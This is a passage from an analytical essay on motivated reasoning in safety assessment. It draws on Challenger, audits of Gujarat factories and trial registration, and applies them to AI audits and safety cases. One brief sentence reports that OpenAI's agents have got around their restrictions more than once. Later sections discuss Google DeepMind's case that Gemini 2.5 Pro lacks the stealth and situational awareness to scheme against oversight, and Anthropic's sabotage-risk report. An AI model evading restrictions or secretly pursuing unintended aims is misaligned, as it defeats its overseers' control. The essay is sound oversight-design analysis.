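She also reads the final meeting differently. NASA's managers routinely attacked contractors' arguments, and this one happened to be for delay. It was also weak by their usual standards. The engineers' own records did not clearly link the leaks to cold, since gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

Their case would have been stronger if they had also looked at the undamaged flights. By the commission's count, the rings suffered damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about one in 300. People who studied only the damaged flights could not see this pattern, because seeing it required comparing them with the undamaged flights, nearly all of which had been warm.

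The two accounts are more compatible than the disagreement between them suggests. Years of normalised damage explain why the evidence looked inconclusive, and the burden of proof explains why inconclusive evidence led to a launch. But they imply different remedies. If Boisjoly was right, a firm rule against launching when in doubt would have been enough that evening. It would have done little in 1983, when hardly anyone doubted that the rings were safe. Catching the problem then would have required someone outside the programme to compare the damage with the original design instead of with the previous flight.

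AI developers may face both problems. OpenAI's agents have got around their restrictions more than once, and a company could come to see blocked attempts as routine. This strengthens thezvi's request that OpenAI count blocked attempts as incidents, since the damaged rings had also held before they failed. But a single disaster cannot show how often such pressure changes a decision. NASA launched 24 earlier shuttle flights with much the same managers, and few people have studied the meetings before those launches as closely.

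### Auditors drawn by lot in Gujarat

If assessors depend on the people they assess, the obvious remedy is to end that dependence. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there that might cause heavy pollution had needed a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

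The system had many of the safeguards that reformers usually ask for. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence. Even so, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, would have cost roughly 40,000.

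Soon after auditors measured pollution at the factories, engineers from independent colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors had reported that 93% of the factories were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

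For the experiment, Duflo and colleagues took 473 factories and chose about half at random for a reformed system with four parts:

- They assigned each factory an auditor by lot, and the factory could not choose another.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
- Independent engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning.
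- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

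The reform did not end false reporting. In the reformed group, 39% of the auditors' readings for smoke particles still lay just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. No one can tell how much each part of the reform contributed, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three together. They think the parts support each other. A factory could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and an auditor who faced rechecks would still profit from a reputation for leniency if factories could choose their auditors. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence in the second year that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but this evidence did not come from random assignment.

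Even if the engineers rechecked only one reading in five, picking readings independently, they would have about an 89% chance of rechecking at least one false reading from an auditor who falsified one at each of ten factories (1 − 0.8^10).

These findings seem to conflict with those of Moore and colleagues, whose agents stayed biased even when they earned more for accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the auditors knew they were inventing readings and could stop when it no longer paid, whereas an agent who sincerely believed that the company was worth $17.6 million did not know there was anything to correct. Duflo and colleagues therefore give good evidence that independence corrects deliberate misreporting, and weaker evidence that it corrects honest self-deception.

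Pollution is also easier to recheck than the safety of an AI model. A second engineer can measure the same chimney's emissions with the same kind of instrument ten days later. A second team could rerun a developer's tests on the same version of a model, or mark a sample of its answers again, but no instrument exists to measure the chance that the model will contribute to a catastrophe next year. If auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with the second team on a question like that, they might learn to give the answer that everyone else gives.

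The regulator in Gujarat also acted on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the study. More truthful reports would probably have changed little if nobody had used them.

### Declaring the outcome in advance

Since about 2000, researchers who run large US medical trials have had to publicly register their main measure of success before they know the results. The same researchers still assess the treatment, but registration removes some of the choices through which their preferences could influence the findings.

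Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main measure. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did.

A useless drug can easily seem to work if researchers may choose the measure after seeing the results. If they record ten unrelated measures, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, at least one will show a benefit about 22% of the time. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the one the researchers had declared in advance. If they had been free to make that measure the main one, the success rate might have looked much as it did before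 2000.

The comparison still cannot show that registration caused the drop. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were registered in advance, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused it. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design does not allow a causal conclusion.

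Some other explanations for the drop in the success rate are ruled out, or at least unlikely. Stronger comparison treatments don't explain it, because researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods. A shortage of company money doesn't either, because companies contributed funds or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. The low success rate is not so strange by itself. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covered 120 very large trials of all kinds, and only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the main measure.

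For AI, this supports registering the decisive tests before anyone runs them. OpenAI's preset pass marks do this only partly, because the holistic judgement that follows restores much of the discretion they remove. Some of that discretion is useful, because testers can discover dangers that nobody thought to register. A company could keep this benefit by letting unregistered findings delay a release but not excuse a failed test. Registration also doesn't fix a badly chosen test, since a developer can register an easy one and pass it honestly.

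### Who assesses the AI developers

Outside assessors already examine some of the most capable AI models. In October 2025 METR, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of Anthropic's reasoning.

METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This avoids the worst feature of the old system in Gujarat, where factories paid their auditors. But METR still depends on the companies for access. It cannot demand documents, so it sees only what a developer agrees to show it. A developer that dislikes one review can also decline to have another, whereas a factory in Gujarat that dropped its auditor had to hire a new one.

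*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers give outsiders access to confidential information, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developers can strongly influence what the assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, which needed OpenAI's approval before publication, fits this pattern.

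Their January 2026 proposal is for auditors to check a company's claims and judge its practices as a whole, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. The auditors would see far more than most assessors do now. The table compares the proposal with the arrangements described so far.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor sees | What the assessed party can do about the findings |
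|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The factory, on three visits a year | Hire a more lenient auditor |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Researchers, by lot | A central fund | The same | Very little |
| METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol | The developer has to agree | Not the developer | The model, and whatever OpenAI shares | Block conclusions that use confidential information |
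| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | The company, under standard terms meant to stop it shopping around | Not settled | Model internals, training, governance records and staff | Correct factual errors and redact the public version |

The proposal is strongest on access and weakest on payment. Brundage and colleagues say that people should urgently explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but they do not make a central fund a condition. They ask auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Disclosure may not help much, since Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* reports that it often fails to correct biased advice and sometimes makes matters worse.

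The proposal also includes a programme to accredit auditors, and a body with government-approved standards that could withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Gujarat's regulator had a similar power, but that power achieved little until engineers began to recheck the auditors' readings. The proposal's closest equivalent to those rechecks is its call for AI companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists to fund independent studies of audit quality. If these studies repeated a random sample of each auditor's work, they could serve the same purpose.

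Even a well-run audit would leave considerable doubt for now. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first is the best that anyone currently achieves, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let auditors rule out that a company had deceived them about something important. Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a larger market for audits. By their own argument, that interest is a reason for others to check the proposal, though not to dismiss it.

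Some developers have since offered assessors more permanent access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators from outside organisations, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who works inside a company can notice things that never reach a report, such as a test that engineers quietly dropped. An evaluator embedded at NASA would have been well placed to see its standards slip between 1981 and 1986, unless she had come to accept the lower standards herself.

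In the third experiment by Moore and colleagues, agents who never met their clients had private estimates that leaned $1.4 million towards the client's side, compared with $3.5 million for agents who did meet them. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11), so it only weakly suggests that contact makes bias worse. A careful company could have the evaluators' own organisation choose them, pay them and move them after a fixed time, and could let them publish without the company's permission.

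Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary. The factories in Gujarat were legally required to submit to audits and faced closure if they refused, yet their auditors still misreported widely. A company that signed the accord can ignore an unwelcome audit without breaking any law, so its auditor has less support than Gujarat's auditors had even before the reform.

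Independence also does not determine how much evidence an assessor should require. An auditor whom the developer cannot dismiss may still fear for its reputation if it approves a model that later does harm, as drug regulators are said to. It could protect itself by always asking for another test. Whoever appoints the auditor could guard against this by giving it the risk threshold and the evidence standard in advance, and asking it to report only whether the model meets them.

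## Designing a safety case against motivated reasoning

An independent auditor still needs an argument to check, and the developer usually writes it. In a safety case, the developer's engineers argue that their system is safe enough, which is also the conclusion their employer wants. In a study by Moore and colleagues, agents valuing a company first argued publicly for one side, and their private estimates then favored that side. Writing a safety case could bias engineers in the same way.

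### Paper safety

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson of MIT, the best-known critic of safety cases, limits the term to an argument for why a system is safe. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, defends the practice but takes three of the critics' complaints seriously. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore the rest. If they start after the design is finished, they cannot use what they learn to improve it. And if all they need is a document, they may produce one that nobody uses.

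The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave explained that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a tick-box exercise (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

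People disagree about what the Nimrod accident shows about safety cases. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says that the inquiry cited their use as a major contributor to the accident. But Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, also concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss, so his complaint was about how people had done the work. This only partly defends safety cases, because a method that works only when its users are careful does little for an organisation that has stopped being careful.

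Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because industries often adopt them after a disaster, as Britain's offshore industry did after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. These industries may have adopted safety cases because they were already dangerous.

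*Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes a related criticism of safety cases for AI. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because the test planes didn't crash. Much of the work on AI safety cases instead starts from a finished model and argues that it is safe because the developer could not find a problem. The paper warns that this approach could turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already wanted to believe. It also cites the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

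### What an explicit argument exposes

White (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, admits that people who write safety cases set out to argue that a system is safe, but says they can claim only what the evidence supports. This is the right rule, but people who reason from a motive often don't notice when they break it.

Writing out a safety argument shows other people where they can challenge it. Safety cases follow a model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out in the 1950s. He distinguished between the data, the claim, and the warrant, which is the reason for thinking that the data support the claim. For a drug-dosing system, the data might be clean trials, the claim that the error rate is below 1%, and the warrant that the old prescriptions used in the trials resemble next year's. An engineer who announces that "testing found the system safe" never has to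 mention the warrant. If she has to write it down, a pharmacist can ask whether it holds for a new drug.

The structure doesn't help if a safety case omits the warrant. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives the example of an AI safety case that claims a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack and cites evidence, but includes no argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

The notation used to draw a safety argument may also affect how biased the argument is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports an experiment on whether notation affects an argument's structure. He says earlier research found confirmation bias extremely difficult, or even impossible, to avoid. The software company BlackBerry QNX says there is some evidence that the widely used Goal Structuring Notation encourages this bias. The company says it has traditionally prepared two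 assurance arguments because of the notation's weaknesses. Hawkins thinks the existing notations are good enough and that engineers need a better process.

### What to settle before testing

A safety case should first define the harm and the use that it covers. Hawkins gives the example of a safety case for an insulin pump, whose main claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". He ties each term to a document, so that "routine", for instance, means use as the user's guide describes. Without such definitions, people can wait for the results and then choose the meanings that fit them. A developer can still game a precise definition by making it narrow. If its case covers only adult wards with a pharmacist on call, it has shown nothing about safety on a children's ward, and its sales staff may not mention this. A reader should therefore compare the stated use with the list of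 customers.

Developers can also define "safe" by comparison, as no worse than what people use now. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many of the human or automated systems used as baselines were never formally certified. A developer could compare its system with a badly run hospital, much as a drug company can compare its drug with a weak rival.

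The plan next sets the risk threshold, the evidence standard and a stopping rule, which determines when testing ends. Fixing all three in advance prevents people from loosening the standard after a bad result, or from testing until they get a good one. Medical researchers register their main measure of success for the same reason. A developer can game this by testing privately first, then registering a test it knows the system will pass. It can also keep finding excuses to void failed runs until the system passes one. The plan should therefore require the developer to report every run, and someone who doesn't know a run's result should decide whether to void it.

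The safety case should also record whose interests determined these choices. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* says that regulators, users and developers all need to decide how much risk they will tolerate, and Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, want a discussion that includes the people affected or their representatives. A written record makes it harder to pass off a commercial preference as a technical judgement, and lets readers see if the developer counted only its own losses. Recording what each group asked for and what it got is more informative than recording that it was consulted, because a company can invite two patients to a meeting, ignore them and still write that it consulted patients.

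### Looking for reasons to doubt

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, would undermine a step of the argument. Some defeaters suggest that a claim is false, such as a report that the dosing system approved a fatal dose at another hospital. Others suggest that the evidence for the claim is inadequate. For example, if the testers wrote all the prescriptions from one template, the system may still be safe, but the trials do not show that it is.

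Reviewers usually look for defeaters once the case is complete. Hawkins wants the authors to do it themselves at every step, while they can still change the design. His insulin pump shows the five ways in which they can respond:

- Users might tamper with the pump. The developers rebut this doubt with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof.
- Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which the list of hazards left out. The developers change the list and the argument.
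- The design document may not match the pump that the factory makes. The developers add an argument for trusting the document, based on who wrote and reviewed it.
- Patients may not follow the user's guide. The hospital has to show that it trains and checks them.
- The list of hazards may still be incomplete. The developers set up monitoring so that users can report new ones.

This habit works against confirmation bias because it requires the authors to look for faults. They can still game it by raising and answering many trivial doubts. Hawkins tells them to concentrate on doubts that could really threaten the conclusion, but the authors decide which those are, and in his example the development team also judges its own answer about tampering.

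*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws. It also suggests ranking defeaters, the doubts that could undermine a safety case, by how much each would affect the conclusion, how likely it is to hold up and how much work it would take to resolve. The last criterion makes sense for planning, but it gives a company in a hurry a reason to leave the doubts that are hardest to resolve until after release.

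Doubts that look small one at a time can add up. If a safety case faces seven independent doubts, each with a 5% chance of being right, there is about a 30% chance that at least one is. A counter-case brings such doubts together in a structured argument that the system is not safe enough. Whoever writes it must define their terms and cite evidence, just as the developer must. Considering the doubts together counteracts a team's tendency to dismiss them one by one.

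A developer can make a counter-case worthless by giving a junior employee a week to write it. The person writing it can also cheat by always asking for more evidence, since no body of evidence is ever complete. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to a similar idea, the "risk case", which Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected. But the risk case's inventors meant it to replace the safety case, so the ministry's decision does not settle whether a counter-case is a useful addition.

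### Remaining doubt and an end date

Some doubts will survive, and the safety case should list each one with the name of the person who accepts it. Otherwise, readers tend to remember "safe enough" and forget the conditions. An easy way to evade this requirement is to write that "some uncertainty remains", which is always true and commits nobody to anything. A developer can also relabel a defeater it failed to answer as remaining doubt. To prevent this, the safety case should explain what would happen if each doubt turned out to be right, and why that risk is acceptable.

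Finally, the case should specify what would invalidate it. A record of safe flights made people complacent about both the Nimrod and the space shuttle, and a fixed condition forces people to look again. This matters especially for AI because, as Lee and colleagues note, many applications rely on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. But a developer can choose a condition that will never apply. For example, a developer that promises to reopen the case after a "significant change" can call every change minor.

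### Putting a number on confidence

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby combined several of these ideas in a method called Assurance 2.0. Assessors first check whether each claim follows from the claims and evidence below it. They then search for defeaters and judge whether any remaining doubts are small enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby call the goal indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

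The method also weighs each piece of evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For instance, a dosing system with an error rate of 0.1% is about 15 times as likely to pass all 299 trials as one with a rate of 1%. But if the trials contain only easy prescriptions that both systems would handle perfectly, passing gives no evidence about which one the hospital has.

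Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to turn such judgements into an overall level of confidence. They took a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. The confidence in each component can be multiplied, which assumes the components are independent, or the doubts can be added up, which never overstates overall confidence even if they are not. The two methods gave nearly the same answer. To be 95% confident in the whole, assessors would have to be about 99.3% confident in every component (0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993). A complete safety case has many more components, so assessors would have to be even more confident in each.

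Motivated reasoning can easily distort these numbers. If an assessor is 98% confident in each of the seven components, her overall confidence is only about 87%. If she raises each figure by 1.3 percentage points, overall confidence reaches 95%, and nobody could prove that any one of those changes was wrong.

Separate lines of argument for the same claim can reduce doubt about it. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being mistaken, there is a 1% chance that both are. But if both depend on the same set of past prescriptions, and there is a 5% chance that these are unrepresentative, no number of extra arguments based on them will bring the doubt below 5%.

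Barrett, Fox and colleagues also suggest getting the component figures from several AI language models acting as a panel of experts. They argue that this would make the figures reproducible and could make the reasoning more transparent. But a reproducible figure can still be wrong, and a developer that chose the models and wrote their instructions could repeat the exercise until it liked the answer. The researchers found it hard to quantify confidence credibly but thought the attempt could improve a safety case. The exercise therefore seems better for finding weak components than for deciding whether the whole case passes.

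### Six reviewers and a Google DeepMind safety case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It argued that a model would need both great stealth and an understanding of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed this model did not have both.

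Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) used Assurance 2.0 to review the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which explained what it meant by its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

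The reviewers tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, an approach they took from Leveson. Each first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one person's opinion. They then worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm, checked the safety case's logic step by step, read the sources it cited and wrote three counter-cases.

Their most basic finding was that the safety case did not define severe harm. Before they could continue, they had to define it themselves, as an incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The intended use was also unclear. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

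The reviewers also had no hazard analysis to check. In older industries, engineers work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and what the system must do to prevent it. The safety case then shows that the system does this. Google DeepMind had published no such analysis with its paper. It may have one, but without seeing it, outsiders could not tell whether the tests covered the right dangers.

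One important premise of the safety case had little support. The premise was that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The safety case described the evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with an intuitive analogy to human employees.

The reviewers answered with two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither loss required stealth. But Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion limit, and both events were accidents, whereas the safety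 case was about a model that causes harm on purpose. The CrowdStrike crash still refutes the premise as Google DeepMind worded it, so Google DeepMind would have to narrow the premise and support it with better evidence.

The reviewers rated the tests themselves more highly. They thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself, but did not say how large the remaining risks were or why it accepted them. The case was also unclear about when it would expire, even though developers are always trying to improve some of the underlying abilities to make models more useful.

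The three counter-cases were objections to the safety case's reliance on tests, on human oversight and on evidence about the product alone. The third was that a developer must also show that its organisation and working methods are sound, as companies in aviation and nuclear power must.

The review has limits. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a real release decision, but could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or had written it as research. They praised it as unusually explicit and said that its gaps reflected the state of the field. They were not neutral about the method, because one of the seven reviewers, Bloomfield, helped to create Assurance 2.0. The review also appeared about a year after the safety case, too late to influence a release. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing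 analysis.

### The dosing system's safety case

Suppose a hospital wants to use the dosing system on its adult wards, and the developer agrees to follow the whole design. They define a dangerous error as an approved dose that either of two outside pharmacists thinks could cause lasting injury. The trials must show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, so the system has to pass 299 trials without an error, and testing ends there. The record shows that the developer asked for 80% confidence because delay would cost it money, that patients' representatives asked for 99%, and that the hospital chose 95%.

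The engineers list the new drug as a defeater because it does not appear in the old records. They exclude it from the permitted use until they have tested it.

A pharmacist from another hospital writes the counter-case. She points out that a fifth of prescriptions are written at night, but night staff used paper until recently, so only 2% of the electronic records come from nights. Tired doctors also write less clearly. If the system makes dangerous errors on 4% of night prescriptions and 0.5% of the rest, its overall rate is 1.2%, which is too high. With only six night prescriptions among the 299 tested, the system would still have about an 18% chance of passing. The developer therefore includes 60 night prescriptions in the test, which cuts that chance to about 3%.

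The system then makes one dangerous error, on a night prescription. It has missed the standard.

The developer proposes to run another 174 trials. It argues that one error in 473 trials is as strong evidence as no errors in 299. That would be true if it had planned 473 trials from the start, but it would have stopped at 299 if there had been no errors, so the extra trials give it a second chance to pass. An engineer then suggests approving the system for daytime use only, since all 239 daytime trials were free of errors. The table shows how each rule would treat a system with a 1% error rate both day and night.

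| Rule after a single error in 299 trials | Chance that the system is approved |
|---|---|
| Reject the system, as planned | 5.0% |
| Run 174 more trials and approve if they are clean | 7.6% |
| Approve for daytime only if the error was at night | 8.0% |
| Approve anyway | 19.9% |

The first two proposals both break the 95% standard, even though they look harmless. If the error had occurred on one particular ward, the engineer who made the daytime proposal might have suggested leaving out that ward instead. A developer willing to drop whatever category contains the error can excuse any single error, which brings the chance back to about 20%.

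The developer could have planned for a second chance honestly. For example, it could have agreed in advance to approve the system if 320 trials produced no errors, or if they produced exactly one and another 257 trials produced none. A system with a 1% error rate would have a 5% chance of passing overall, but the test would take longer.

The hospital rejects this version, and the engineers fix the fault. The new version needs fresh trials, but a developer could keep making trivial changes and retesting until a version passed by chance. A system with a 1% error rate would have about an even chance of passing at least one of 14 such tests. The plan therefore halves the permitted chance of a wrong approval with each new attempt. The second attempt requires 368 clean trials, and the total chance of a wrong approval stays below 10% however often the developer tries.

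The new version passes all 368. The safety case reports both tests and names the hospital's medical director as the person accepting the remaining risk that pharmacists will check less carefully once they trust the system. The safety case becomes invalid if the developer changes the model, if the hospital adds a drug to the permitted list without testing it, or if a monthly check of 500 random approvals finds five or more dangerous errors. If the true error rate is 1%, the checks have about a 56% chance of finding that many in any one month and more than a 90% chance of doing so at least once in three months. If the rate is 0.3%, a false alarm will occur in about 2% of months. If the developer had chosen a trigger of 15 errors, even a system with a 2% error rate would set it off in only about one month in twelve.

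### Do these techniques improve decisions?

Nobody has good evidence that safety cases make systems safer. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who all work in the field, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. They found that the main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. They reject some of Leveson's objections but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* says that people adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

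The evidence is also stronger for some design choices than for others. Mathematically, a preset standard limits how often a bad system passes, as long as people keep to the standard and the trials are representative. Trial registration and the audits in Gujarat provide indirect evidence that advance commitments and outside checks change what people report. There is no comparable evidence for lists of defeaters, counter-cases or end dates. Hawkins illustrates his method with an imaginary safety case and does not compare it with another method.

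The Google DeepMind review shows that outsiders can find serious gaps in four person-months, but it is unclear whether the structured method helped them do so. The reviewers say they noticed many of their concerns when they first read the case individually, and that the more experienced people noticed more. They had studied the method beforehand, so it may have helped even then, but no second team reviewed the same case without it. Nobody knows whether the review changed a decision.

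Habli and colleagues explain that better studies are rare because companies seldom publish their safety cases and no manager will pay to build the same system twice to compare two methods. They recommend observing how engineers work and testing rival explanations of how a safety case might help or harm.

Small experiments would be cheaper. Researchers could plant known faults in some versions of a simulated dosing system and give the versions to forty teams. Half the teams would write an ordinary safety case, and the other half would also list defeaters and write a counter-case. Both groups would have the same number of hours. Researchers could count how many faulty systems each group approved and how many sound ones it rejected. The second count matters because a method that led teams to reject every system would also catch every faulty one.
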